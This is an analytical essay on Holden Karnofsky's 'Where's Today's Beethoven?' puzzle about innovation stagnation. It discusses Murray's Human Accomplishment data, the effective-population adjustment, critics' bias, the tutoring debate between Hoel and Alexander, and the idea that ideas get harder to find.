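# Where's Today's Beethoven? Karnofsky's puzzle about great art and science in a growing population

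## What is the puzzle, and what do Karnofsky's data show?

"Where's today's Beethoven?" is a question about why so many of the most admired artists and scientists lived long ago. The world has far more people than in 1800, and a larger share of them can read, eat properly and get an instrument or a degree. On the face of it, there should be more people of Beethoven's ability today, including a few who surpass him.

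Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *Where's Today's Beethoven?* on his blog, Cold Takes, in early 2022. He asks the reader to suppose that Beethoven was, at least in some sense, the greatest musician of all time, and then to explain why nobody has surpassed him in roughly 200 years. Because the pattern could be peculiar to classical music, he also asks where today's Darwin, Shakespeare and Ramanujan (the largely self-taught Indian mathematician of the early twentieth century) are. Athens in the fifth century BC had a few hundred thousand inhabitants, only some of whom could read, yet they included Aeschylus, Sophocles, Euripides, Socrates and Plato. Many modern cities are at least as large, and Karnofsky wonders what the world would look like if they could do the same.

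Karnofsky calls the general pattern "innovation stagnation": acclaimed work fails to keep pace with the number of people able to produce it. He weighs three explanations. The golden age hypothesis is that some past societies were better than ours at producing innovation, in which case we should find out what they did and copy it. The bad taste hypothesis is that critics favour the past, so the decline is partly or wholly an illusion. The innovation as mining hypothesis is that people find ideas rather than make them, and each idea found leaves the rest harder to find. Karnofsky thinks the third hypothesis explains most of the pattern and the second explains some of it.

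All three take for granted that there is a decline to explain. Whether there is one depends on what you divide by.

### Murray's list of great people

The long-run evidence, from 1400 to 1950, comes from a single book, *Human Accomplishment* (2003), by Charles Murray, a highly controversial American political scientist best known for *The Bell Curve*. Murray set out to list the people who mattered most in the arts and sciences between 800 BC and 1950. For each field, he gathered histories, encyclopaedias and biographical dictionaries, and recorded whom they mention and how much space they give each person. He counted anyone who appears in at least half of a field's sources as a "significant figure", which produced a list of about 4,000 people. He then turned the mentions and space into an index score, scaled so that the lowest-scoring person in each field gets 1 and the most prominent gets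 100. Beethoven and Mozart tie for first place in Western music, Shakespeare leads Western literature, Darwin leads biology and Newton leads physics.

Murray takes the scores to measure real excellence. In his summary of the book for the Cato Institute's newsletter, he gave its main message as "Excellence exists", followed by a call to celebrate it. Kirkus Reviews was more sceptical and compared the procedure to a search engine that ranks artists by their hits. Murray answers that Shakespeare gets more attention than everyone else because he wrote better.

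In the Cold Takes *Supplement for "Where's today's Beethoven?"*, Karnofsky says that he largely disagrees with the conclusions of Murray's book. He uses its scores only as a record of acclaim, meaning a person's standing among professional critics and historians. That seems the right way to use them, because a measure of acclaim can vary with the language of the reference works behind it, whereas a measure of excellence shouldn't. Wolfgang Kasper, an economist who admired the book, noted in *In Pursuit of Truth and Beauty* (2005) that Murray had leaned on English-language reference works. He argued that French or German encyclopaedias would have produced somewhat different ratings, and he wondered whether Byron really deserves 42 points to Cervantes's 32.

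### Three charts and one decline

Karnofsky's charts cover only Europe and the United States after 1400, because nearly all the times and places where acclaim in the list is most concentrated are either within that range or in ancient Greece, which he covers separately.

Karnofsky's first chart counts acclaimed figures per year, smoothed with a moving average. One line covers science and the other covers art, literature and music. Both rise up to 1950, so this chart shows no stagnation. He also tried weighting each person by index score, so that Beethoven counts about ten times as much as Prokofiev, but it made little difference.

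The second chart divides by population. Science per head rises. Art per head is roughly level, except perhaps from about 1450 to 1650, when it was some 50% higher than in the centuries that followed. Karnofsky doesn't make much of this bulge. The chart shows no clear fall, although the puzzle's title suggests one.

Only the third chart shows a decline, and it does so for both art and science. In it, Karnofsky divides by what he calls the "effective population", the number of people with enough education, health and opportunity to have a realistic chance of producing top work. The size of the decline is therefore no more reliable than the estimate of that population.

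There is a wrinkle, because Murray worked from the same list and did report a fall per head, usually starting some time in the nineteenth century. A grid in the Cold Takes supplement goes a long way towards explaining how the two men could see different things. It gives the number of significant figures per million people for each half-century, where "people" means an estimate of everyone born in the period. Part of it looks like this:

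| Country | 1500–1549 | 1600–1649 | 1750–1799 | 1800–1849 | 1850–1899 | 1900–1949 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 0.62 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 1.89 | 1.32 | 1.02 |
| France | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Germany | 1.18 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 1.41 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Italy | 2.02 | 1.74 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Netherlands | 3.14 | 5.42 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.90 |
| Switzerland | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.43 | 0.56 | 1.72 | 2.71 |
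| United States | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The highest value in the grid is for the Netherlands in 1600–1649, the time of Rembrandt and Descartes, but it is imprecise because it rests on only 23 people out of 4.24 million. Britain's rate is based on more people, with 77 figures in 1750–1799, and it fell from 2.48 in that period to 1.02 in the first half of the twentieth century. Germany's fell from 1.41 to 0.83 in about a hundred years. Both countries show a nineteenth-century decline, but France's rate held steady, Switzerland's rose steeply, and the United States ended about where it began. Much of the decline disappears when the countries are combined. A simple average over all twelve countries in the full grid is 1.15 for 1750–1799 and 1.14 for 1900–1949. This average is not Karnofsky's, and it is only a rough guide because it gives Norway as much weight as Germany.

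The trend also depends on how long a period the chart covers. Britain's figure was 1.02 in the early twentieth century, close to its 1.10 in 1550–1599. On a chart that begins in 1400, the late fall follows a long rise, so there is little overall slope.

Weighting may account for some of the rest. In his graph for the hard sciences, Murray found that from the early 1800s the summed index scores fell relative to population while the number of significant figures stayed high. Count heads and science looks healthy; weight by eminence and it looks as if it is slipping. This sits a little awkwardly with Karnofsky's remark that weighting hardly matters. The two don't seem to disagree about the underlying counts, at any rate. Murray's own worked example, France in 1850–1870, has 54 figures in a population of 35.7 million, or 1.5 per million, against 1.40 in the grid for the whole half-century. (Twenty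 years of figures over the standing population is the same unit as fifty years over two and a half times that population, which is how the grid estimates births.)

Kasper found the decline per head implausible and attributed it to the method. He argued that centres of excellence attract migrants, so their populations grow faster than their stock of talent. He also argued that research teams have replaced the lone discoverer who gets an encyclopaedia entry, and that reference works are slow to recognise people. Migration could explain a decline in California or Paris, but it can explain little of one in Europe and North America combined, because people who move within that region stay in the denominator. Murray anticipated the objection about teams. He also counted scientific events instead of people and found the same decline, even though his inventory splits complex modern work into many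 entries, such as 19 for the invention of the radio and 100 for the structure of the atom. He disagrees that reference works are slow to recognise people, and thinks they give the recent past too much space.

### How the effective population works

Nobody has a count of the people who could have become Beethoven. As a substitute, the Cold Takes supplement multiplies the population by an index that tracks the share of people with a reasonable level of education and health. Only the index's growth is meaningful, not its absolute level.

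To get that growth, Karnofsky collected estimates of literacy, urbanisation, extreme poverty and university degrees, and chose a best-guess annual rate for each period. His rule of thumb was to stay near whichever of the four was changing fastest. Multiplying all four together would count the same people several times, since the literate, the urban and the educated overlap. Averaging them would slow the index's growth once more than 90% of people could read, because literacy could barely rise further even while cities and universities were expanding quickly. These reasons are sensible, but staying near the fastest indicator makes the index grow faster than an average would, which makes the decline look bigger.

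For the years after 1930, he used a more detailed source, the researcher counts in the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They implied growth of 2.5% to 5% a year, far above his estimates for most earlier periods. The resulting charts showed productivity falling sharply, mostly because of growth estimates he didn't trust. So he made a second series, which caps the index's growth at 2% a year, and used it for the charts in his post. He reports that the cap made little difference to the results.

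It doesn't change the direction. If output per head is flat, then dividing by anything that grows faster than population must produce a decline, as Karnofsky himself points out. The size is another matter. Write the measured productivity as

output ÷ (population × index)

and hold output per head constant for 200 years. The measured fall is then just the growth of the index over those 200 years, (1 + g)^200, where g is its annual growth rate. The following sums are not Karnofsky's. At 0.5% a year, productivity appears to fall by a factor of 2.7. At 1% the factor is 7.3, and at 2% it is 52. The art and science are identical in all three cases, and the people are too.

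The cap makes a similar difference to the modern charts. Over ninety years, an index growing at 2% rises about sixfold. At 2.5% it rises ninefold, and at 5% about eightyfold. A claim that capable people today are ten times less productive than their predecessors therefore depends heavily on the growth rate of the index. In his list of what further research should improve, Karnofsky notes that the amount of stagnation is very sensitive to the estimate of effective population.

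Murray had already made much the same adjustment in 2003, under the name "de facto population". He guessed that 10% of Europeans had a realistic chance of doing great work in 1400, 25% in 1800 and 75% in 1950, and warned readers not to give these guesses much weight. They imply that the share grew by about 0.7% a year from 1800 to 1950, and that if the rate of great work per head of the total population had stayed constant since 1400, the rate per head of the de facto population would have fallen by a factor of 7.5. On this basis he concluded that the West had been in decline since the end of the Renaissance. Using the number of doctorates instead would have shown a much steeper decline. He reports that in the United States between 1900 and 1950, the number of doctorates in scientific, medical and technological fields grew about sixteen times faster than the population.

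### Should the adjustment be there at all?

Readers rightly questioned the denominator, the effective population, because the result depends heavily on it. One commenter in *Comments for shorter Cold Takes pieces*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone as gifted as Beethoven would probably have received a musical education even around 1800, so the later spread of schooling improved his prospects much less than the average person's. If so, the effective population should grow more slowly than the number of people with access to education, and the measured decline would be smaller but would not disappear.

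Ben Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested a stronger version, in which perhaps about one person in 10 million is a top innovator and wider education or urbanisation doesn't change that share. On this assumption the index never grows, so plain population is the right denominator, the second chart needs no further adjustment, and the puzzle mostly disappears.

In *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*, Karnofsky finds this hard to believe. He replies that adequate nutrition and contact with a culture of innovation surely matter, and that innovators have been heavily concentrated in particular places for much of history. Another participant in the comment thread asked whether all the geniuses before 1900 were supposed to have come from the upper classes. For the theory to work, talent would have to run in families that were also near the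 top of the income scale, a possibility that a commenter sketched without endorsing it.

Murray's American data are evidence against the idea that a constant fraction of people rise to the top wherever they are. By 1950 New England, New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey had produced 184 significant figures, more than seven times as many as the 24 from the states of the old Confederacy. Yet in 1900, by Murray's count, the Northeast had 20.6 million people, less than twice the South's 12.1 million white inhabitants. Either the place where gifted children grew up greatly affected what they achieved, or it greatly affected whether historians noticed them. Karnofsky's reply shows that opportunity matters, but it doesn't show that opportunity for the exceptionally gifted grew as fast as literacy or degrees did. The milder objection therefore still stands, and an index that grows more slowly than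 his looks quite defensible.

Fernando Pereira, another reader, objected that as culture grows, fields divide, fame becomes local, and the number of people competing in any one field ends up far below the headline estimate. Karnofsky grants that there are many more musical genres than there used to be, but he replies that critics still argue about the best music or film overall, and that the total number of people trying to be musicians or authors has risen. This seems a fair answer for counts that pool a whole art form. Splitting could still matter if critics can no longer keep up with each other's specialties, but then the cause would be how much critics can follow, not the size of the population.

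### Films, albums, shows, games and books

Murray's list stops in 1950. For technology since the 1930s, Karnofsky could use economists' productivity statistics. For the arts he had to assemble his own data, and new art forms made comparison over time harder. A person who would once have painted might now direct films, and television and video games meet some of the demand that novels used to meet. The best recent ranking of visual art he could find was a paper that names only eight works as the most important of the twentieth century, six of them made between 1907 and 1919. He also could not find a credible ranking that includes both Beethoven and Kanye West.

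So he took each art form separately. The supplement on Cold Takes lists his sources: the top 1,000 films from They Shoot Pictures, Don't They? (TSPDT); the top 1,000 albums from Acclaimed Music; *Rolling Stone*'s 100 best television shows, each dated by its first season; and 100 video games from a Wikipedia page that combines several best-of lists. For books he used the website The Greatest Books, which covers 1400 to the present on one basis.

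The unadjusted counts of acclaimed films and albums fall in the later decades, just before television and games rise. When the counts are divided by effective population, each form generally peaks early and then declines. Film is a partial exception, with a second spike at about the time colour became standard. Fiction has a large peak around 1600 that is mostly due to Shakespeare. The book series also drops at the end, which Karnofsky attributes to recent books not having had time to get onto lists.

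Karnofsky calls the effective-population estimates "especially suspect" here and doesn't particularly stand behind the adjusted charts. He doesn't entirely believe the unadjusted charts either. He can't accept that great films were already becoming rarer before 1970, or that popular music collapsed after 1980 and never recovered, and he suspects the problem lies with the critics.

The trend also depends partly on how long Karnofsky made the lists. In an earlier version with only the top 100 films and albums, albums rose as films declined, and television and games rose as albums declined. With 1,000 entries the pattern is less tidy, and recent films look somewhat better. He decided against using all 3,000 albums on the site because he thought so long a list would favour the present through sheer volume, which may be right. A top 1,000 can be used to see when the most acclaimed work was made,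 but not whether the total amount of good work increased, because its length is fixed and one decade can gain places only if another loses them. Murray's list could at least reflect such an increase, since a person gets in by appearing in half the sources and doesn't have to displace anyone else.

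## Were past societies better at producing genius, or do critics favour the past?

Some past societies may have been better than ours at innovation because of how people lived there. Karnofsky has mostly seen this golden age hypothesis expressed as nostalgia, and says he has never seen anyone defend it in detail against the other two hypotheses. There are at least two possible causes, though. Murray emphasises what creative people believed, and the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel emphasises how they learned.

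### Purpose and shared ideals

In Kasper's summary, Murray starts from Aristotle's principle that people naturally apply their best abilities to demanding tasks. Since the urge to excel is always present, he looks for the conditions that let people act on it. Creative people need a sense that their lives have a purpose, and enough autonomy to pursue it. Murray thinks social consensus in East Asia and, after the eleventh century, demands for submission in the Islamic world often denied them that autonomy. They also need a rich tradition to work in, and a shared idea of truth, beauty and the good by which others can judge their work. Wealth and cities help, and wars do surprisingly little harm.

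This may explain why some places did better than others. It is harder to explain a decline in the West after 1800 this way, because most people were gaining autonomy then. Physicists also kept believing in truth, yet Karnofsky's adjusted chart falls for science as well as for art. A loss of shared ideals is more plausible in the arts, but it would also distort the measurement there, because if critics no longer agree about what beauty is, fewer artists will appear in enough reference works to make Murray's list, however good they are.

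### The end of the private tutor

Hoel set out his theory in *Why we stopped making Einsteins*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He uses "aristocratic tutoring" to mean an adult expert spending a lot of time with a child, often living in the house, and discussing ideas instead of preparing for tests. Bertrand Russell had several such tutors and didn't go to school until he was 16. John Stuart Mill's father started him on Greek at three and Latin at eight. A family tutor called Max Talmud introduced the twelve-year-old Einstein to geometry. Hoel also cites the education researcher Benjamin Bloom, who found in the 1980s that the average pupil with a tutor did better than 98% of pupils in an ordinary class. Hoel thinks that mass schooling was fairer and made most people better off, but that we lost the very best minds because of it.

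In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Hoel On Aristocratic Tutoring*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected mainly on the basis of proportions. Suppose half of past geniuses had tutors and would not have become geniuses without them. Ending the practice would then halve the number of geniuses. More generally (the formula is not Alexander's), if a share s of past geniuses had tutors, losing the tutors can reduce the number of geniuses by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). Murray's guesses about the de facto population implied a fall by a factor of 7.5. Tutoring could explain all of that only if 87% of past geniuses had tutors and none of them would have succeeded otherwise.

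Alexander thinks the real share was probably well below half. His counterexamples are Newton, Mozart, Darwin, Pasteur, Dickens and Edison. Pasteur was the son of a poor tanner and went to an ordinary school, and Dickens worked in a sweatshop as a child. Alexander adds that private tutors are still common in music, so if they mattered so much, music should have kept its geniuses while science lost them. But people treat music as a typical case of decline.

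Hoel replied in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Objections to the importance of aristocratic tutoring* that most of the six had tutors. Mozart's father was a professional music teacher, and Edison's mother had been a schoolteacher. Dickens's mother taught him at home. Newton had a tutor at Cambridge, where tutors had largely replaced lectures. Hoel concedes only that Pasteur had none. His case that Darwin was tutored as a child is weaker, because the two governesses he names, Miss Thorley and Miss Ludwig, taught Darwin's own children decades later. On music, he quotes a classical musician who says private tuition in composing has almost vanished. He points out that chess players and athletes still get intensive individual coaching, and their standards keep rising.

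He also says he never claimed a single cause. He agrees that ideas are getting harder to find, and offers tutoring as the missing part of the explanation. In a comment under the reply, Alexander answers that this makes the theory much weaker. If a parent's teaching counts, he says, then so does the teaching that millions of homeschooled children get today, and the advice should be to homeschool. If Cambridge counts, someone should check whether Oxford and Cambridge produce more geniuses than equally selective American universities.

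Alexander has the stronger argument. Too few past geniuses had tutoring in the narrow sense, and a definition broad enough to cover them also covers too many children today for a decline in tutoring to explain a shortage of geniuses. Hoel's biographies also lack a comparison group. He says nearly all aristocrats had tutors, which would include nearly all of those who achieved nothing.

The timing is also awkward for Hoel. He relies on Karnofsky's adjusted chart, which ends in 1950, but says that tutors remained a common supplement to schooling until the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the decline in the chart therefore came before the decline in tutoring that is supposed to explain it. Hoel could reply that mass schooling added millions of people without tutors to the effective population, which would lower the average even while aristocrats still had tutors. That would be coherent,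 but it would mean that the old system kept working but did not spread.

### Ancient Greece

Ancient Greece is the most impressive candidate for a golden age. The supplement on Cold Takes counts 28 significant figures there in 450–401 BC, including Hippocrates, Euripides, Democritus and Socrates. That is 22.86 per million people, over four times the Dutch peak of 1600–1649. Murray's list includes 72 people from before 400 BC, of whom 66 are Greek.

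The rate is much less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Karnofsky found no good population data, so he assumed, based on Wikipedia, that 500,000 people were alive at any one time. But the 28 people came from all over the Greek world. Hippocrates was from the island of Cos, and Democritus was from Abdera in Thrace. If the population they came from was 2.1 million, Greece's rate would only equal the Dutch rate. On the other hand, many Greeks had no education or civil rights, so the number who could compete was far smaller than the population, and the rate among them would be higher.

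Karnofsky attributes the Greek figures to a burst of demand and effort. He suggests that Greece may have been the first civilisation to prize the kind of new ideas that critics now celebrate, and that its people got to the easy ones first. He compares them to the first person to work on a puzzle, who may make the most noteworthy progress without having the best technique. Aristotle and Hippocrates did the basic theorising that a discipline needs at its founding, and Karnofsky doubts such work would be nearly as useful today. The enthusiasm didn't spread elsewhere and eventually faded, and demand rose again only in modern Europe.

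This concedes something to the golden age hypothesis, because a culture that prizes new ideas when no other does is surely good at producing them. But Karnofsky denies that we could gain by copying such a culture, because he doubts that Greek demand and effort were high by modern standards. His doubt is plausible, though nobody has measured either one.

### Early peaks and no mechanism

Karnofsky has two further reasons to doubt that changes in culture were the main cause. The first is that his adjusted charts peak early and then decline fairly steadily. If culture were the main cause, he would expect a choppier line, with some late peaks higher than the early ones.

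His argument works better for Europe as a whole than for single countries. The Dutch rate fell from its peak to zero in 1800–1849, and Norway's rose from 0.75 to 3.22 significant figures per million within fifty years. These are small numbers of people, but the rates certainly fluctuate, and adding the countries together hides the fluctuations. Local conditions may well affect where great work gets done. Kasper mentions the geographer Peter Hall, who found that creative bursts in cities often last only briefly, while talent and demand coincide. A series of such bursts in different places is compatible with a steady trend for the continent.

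Karnofsky's other reason is that he has heard no convincing account of what past cultures did better. Some people blame modern universities for stifling curiosity. He replies that a larger share of people than ever can afford to follow their curiosity without a university, and that there are more potential patrons. Yet most breakthroughs still come from people with conventional credentials. Musicians and novelists, moreover, have no equivalent of academia. Film and television involve a lot of bureaucracy, but the measured decline in art began before either existed.

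### Rankings that favour the past

According to the bad taste hypothesis, the problem lies with the people who rank the work rather than the people who do it. To check whether rankings favour the past, Karnofsky charted well-known lists of the greatest baseball and basketball players by the middle year of each player's career. The results look "ridiculous" to him, because he has little doubt that the standard of play has risen a lot in both sports.

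Daniel Eck, a statistician at the University of Illinois, tested the same suspicion in Chance's *Challenging Nostalgia and Performance Metrics in Baseball*. He estimated how many men in their twenties had been eligible to play in the major leagues in each era. Men from the eras up to 1950 make up 17.8% of the total. Yet players who started by 1950 take six of the top ten places by one version of wins above replacement, a statistic that measures a player's total contribution to his team. If talent were equally common in every era, the chance of six or more of the ten coming from that period would be about 1 in 290. The result holds under most of his alternative weightings, but two of his four lists no longer show a clear bias when he weights the population by how many Americans called baseball their favourite sport.

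Eck suggests asking the same question about artists and scientists. But his test rests on the assumption that more people means more talent, so applying it to composers would only restate the Beethoven puzzle. In baseball there is other evidence that players have improved, such as faster pitching. Wins above replacement is also calculated from match records, so its bias can't come from nostalgia. Eck says it favours early players because it compares them with their contemporaries, who were weaker than later players.

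Music has no measure equivalent to pitching speed, but critics have redone some of their lists of the best music. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, pointed Karnofsky to a comparison of *Rolling Stone*'s 2004 and 2021 lists of the 500 greatest songs. Voters both times put the peak of popular music a few decades in the past, but that peak moved forward by about 7 years in the 17 years between the lists.

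Some shift towards newer songs is to be expected, since the later voters had 17 more years of music to choose from. But the balance among older songs also changed. Songs from the 1960s fell from 203 places to 108, while those from the 1990s rose from 22 to 70. Voters in 2004 could already have chosen nearly all of those 1990s songs, so judgements of them must have changed.

That could mean that people overrate the music of their youth, as Clancy suspects, or that the magazine asked different people. For the new list, it polled over 250 musicians, critics and industry figures, from Angelique Kidjo to Megan Thee Stallion (Louisville Public Media, 2021). FlowingData's *defining the greatest albums of all time* (2024) attributes much of the change in the magazine's similar list of albums between 2003 and 2020 to who did the ranking. Either way, the apparent peak depends on the voters. Film critics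 seem steadier. Clancy found that the average release year of the top ten in *Sight and Sound*'s polls, held once a decade, stays around 1945.

Some of the bias may come from delayed recognition. Kasper objects to Murray that reference works are slow to recognise people, such as the economists Hayek and Schumpeter, whom scholars cite much more now than in their lifetimes. But delay can't explain a decline that was already under way between 1800 and 1950, as Karnofsky told readers who thought that we just don't know yet who today's Beethoven is. Kasper also objects that much creative energy has moved from discovery to practical innovation, which Murray largely leaves out. A review of Murray's book on the Bayesian Investor blog lists other possible measures, including lives saved, patents and the number of people whose work sold a million copies, and argues that most of them wouldn't show a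 decline.

### Popularity and head starts

Critics also influence each other, and Karnofsky suspects that peer pressure alone does a lot to preserve an early consensus. The best experimental evidence that this can happen comes from a study of pop songs. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

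Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Quality, as measured by the independent listeners' choices, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

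*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though not for the market as a whole.

Teenagers choosing free songs differ greatly from critics judging music over two centuries. Still, Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing and critical acclaim also play a part. Outside the experiments, music also doesn't all start out equally popular. Beethoven's admirers had more than a century to recruit others before anyone heard Charles Mingus. Karnofsky's friend Luke Muehlhauser thinks that listeners with a complete knowledge of music theory and history would put Mingus in Beethoven's league. The experiments can't show that he is right about Mingus, but they do show that a small difference in quality is compatible with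 a huge difference in reputation.

### Crowded fields

Even critics without prejudice could miss great work because there is too much of it. Vadim A., a reader of Karnofsky's, imagines that a few centuries ago 100 serious books came out each year, and that educated people read and discussed perhaps 50 of them. Today there might be 10,000, but the public has time for only about 500. Even if 5,000 of the new books are as good as the old 50, most of them will never be widely read or discussed.

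Something like this seems to happen in science. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with those in the next. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one that publishes 100,000, so the ranking changes much less in larger fields. In electrical engineering, the top 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans argue that overloaded readers rely on well-known papers, and that new ideas crowd each other out when they arrive too quickly.

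Chu and Evans acknowledge that their data can't rule out other causes, though field size has an effect beyond that of time. Another possible cause is that newer papers really are less important, as you would expect if ideas get harder to find. Chu and Evans also think that crowding, besides hiding good work, may push researchers to frame their work around familiar papers and avoid very novel ideas, in which case some of the stagnation would be real.

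Karnofsky thinks crowding is probably a big part of the explanation, but he doubts it is the whole explanation. If there are 100 times as many musicians, critics may miss most of the good ones, but the very best should still win acclaim, and they should be better than the best of a smaller group. He sees no sign of this, and the most acclaimed people on his lists tend to come early in a field's history.

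Another reader, who goes by hippydipster, suggested that part of Beethoven's greatness is the distance between him and everyone else, and that this distance shrinks when there are three dozen people as good. Should the gap between first and second shrink as a field grows? Karnofsky said it wasn't obvious to him either way. Order statistics, the mathematics of the largest and second-largest values in a sample, gives an answer, and it depends on how talent is distributed. The calculations in this table are not his:

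| Distribution of talent | Expected best of 1,000 | Expected best of 100,000 | Expected gap between first and second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 3.2 | 4.4 | shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 |
| Exponential (multiples of the mean) | 7.5 | 12.1 | stays at 1.0 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 (multiples of the minimum) | 56 | 560 | grows from 28 to 280 |

If talent is normally distributed, as height roughly is, extreme talent is very rare and the gap between the top people shrinks as the field grows. With exponential tails the gap stays the same, and with heavier tails, such as those of the Pareto distribution economists often use for wealth, it grows. So hippydipster is right if talent is roughly normal, but wrong if it has a heavy tail.

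Karnofsky is right about the level of the best person in all three cases, although under a normal distribution a hundredfold increase in population raises that level by only 1.2 standard deviations. His reply also assumes that critics find the best person. Suppose they can still assess only 1,000 people, picked more or less at random from the 100,000. Under the same normal distribution, the best person they find will average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the same as when the population was 1,000, and there is a 99% chance that they miss the true best. Real critics do better than chance because publishers and word of mouth do some sorting for them, but Karnofsky's reply becomes weaker the more they rely on luck.

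Baseball illustrates the difference between standing out and being good. *Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling* (Yan, Burgos and colleagues, 2022) matches the best performer of each season to the most talented person in that season's estimated pool of potential players, the second best to the second most talented, and so on. A player scores highly by standing far above his peers and by coming from a large pool. Babe Ruth stood further above his peers as a home-run hitter than Barry Bonds did, but Bonds gets the higher talent score because his pool was much larger. Ruth still comes fourth overall on one of the paper's main career rankings. The scores depend on how accurately the pool is estimated, and Karnofsky's effective population has the same weakness.

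Nobody knows which distribution fits composers' talent. Beethoven's score in Murray's list is about ten times Prokofiev's, but the scores measure acclaim, so the gap doesn't establish that talent has a heavy tail. Salganik and colleagues found that social influence alone makes success more unequal.

### Karnofsky's update

After reading the responses, Karnofsky wrote that he had undersold the bad taste hypothesis, partly because he had felt awkward saying that plenty of modern music is as impressive or enjoyable as Beethoven's and lacks only the reputation. He had also listened repeatedly to the Beach Boys' *Pet Sounds*, the top album on the Acclaimed Music list, to try to understand its genius. This moved him further towards thinking that critics get things wrong.

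Karnofsky still sees no golden age worth returning to. But he now allows that anyone who could ignore reputation and enjoy art on its own terms might find no stagnation to explain, and no need to hope for more artists. He makes an exception for science and technology, since critics' tastes can't account for the whole pattern in technology, and he still thinks growth will fall unless there are more innovators.

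## Do ideas get harder to find, in science and in art?

Karnofsky needs an explanation other than critics' tastes, at least for technology. His main explanation is "innovation as mining," the hypothesis that a field's output depends mostly on how many people are searching for ideas and how many easy ones are left.

Karnofsky expects that when a new technology or somebody's striking success draws people into a field, they find the easy ideas first, so output is very high at the start. Later arrivals get less for the same work, so output per person falls, although total output can hold steady or rise if enough new people keep arriving. His adjusted charts roughly fit this pattern. But they would also fit it if critics gave the founders of each field reputations that nobody could later match, so the hypothesis that ideas get harder to find needs evidence that doesn't depend on critics.

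### The forager model

Alexander worked out the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument*, his follow-up to the dispute with Hoel. He imagines foragers who have twelve hours of daylight and can teleport home at night, so only the walk out takes time. Untouched ground yields 100 points an hour. The first forager starts right beside the camp and collects 1,200 points. Later, the ground near camp is bare and the ground six hours away is half depleted. A forager who walks there has six hours left and collects 50 points an hour, or 300 in total. She is as skilled and works as hard as the first forager, but she gets a quarter as much. In the analogy, the day is a scientist's career and the walk is the time it takes to learn what others have already discovered.

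Part-timers do much worse as the ground near camp is depleted. A weaver who forages for two hours a day starts out with a sixth of a full-timer's yield. Now suppose the ground near camp is 99% depleted and the ground three hours away is half depleted. The weaver doesn't have time to reach the farther ground, so she collects 2 points. The full-timer walks for three hours, forages for nine and collects 450, which is 225 times as much. Alexander thinks something similar happened to amateur scientists. Bayes was a minister and Leeuwenhoek a businessman, but amateurs seem to make important discoveries much less often now.

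The model also predicts that scientists will be older when they make their discoveries, because they have more to learn first. This should affect the most brilliant scientists least, since they learn faster and may notice things that others missed in well-studied areas. The trends shouldn't apply in fields that earlier generations had no means of practising, such as machine learning, which requires computers.

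The evidence on age fits the model fairly well. Alexander cites a study of great twentieth-century discoveries by Jones and Weinberg, who found that since 1980 physicists have done their prize-winning work at an average age of 48. Young physicists made many of the breakthroughs of the 1920s and 1930s, when quantum mechanics was new, which also fits the model. But older scientists also control laboratories and get the credit for what happens in them, which could produce the same trend. Alexander guesses that the trends are about 75% mechanical and 25% political. He tried to check machine learning separately but couldn't reach a conclusion, because most winners of its top prizes had been working on its forerunners for decades.

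### New fields

Innovation needn't slow down if people keep opening new fields where discoveries are easy. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about how science works, made this point to Karnofsky with the example of Alan Turing, who worked in what must have seemed an obscure branch of logic and found a new field full of easy discoveries. In *There is still plenty of low-hanging fruit in science*, Schwichtenberg goes further and argues that knowledge is like a fractal, in that each discovery opens up new areas with easy problems. Quantum mechanics, for instance, led to quantum computing and quantum cryptography. He also warns that old discoveries look easier in hindsight than they were. For example, people had wheels for thousands of years before anyone put them on luggage.

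Karnofsky replies that founding a field has become rarer. He counts six fields in Wikipedia's list of natural and formal sciences that took their modern form by about the seventeenth century, including physics, chemistry and biology. Only three or four date from the nineteenth or twentieth, although far more people were doing science by then. He argues that people can discover modern chemistry only once, and that there may not be many other fields as fundamental.

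This count is too crude to support a firm conclusion. Reference works tend to list a new field under the one it grew out of, as they do with genetics under biology. A list of top-level fields would therefore favour old ones even if scientists were opening new ones faster than ever. A better test would be whether total progress across old and new fields keeps pace with the effort going in.

### Growth and research effort

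Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for the American economy. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

For the economy as a whole, growth means growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It rises when people find better ways to use both. Research effort is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire, so effort stays the same if spending and wages both quadruple.

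Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23 and growth fell by a factor of less than 2. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. This total includes the gains from new industries, so new fields have not kept research productivity constant, at least as far as productivity statistics measure those gains.

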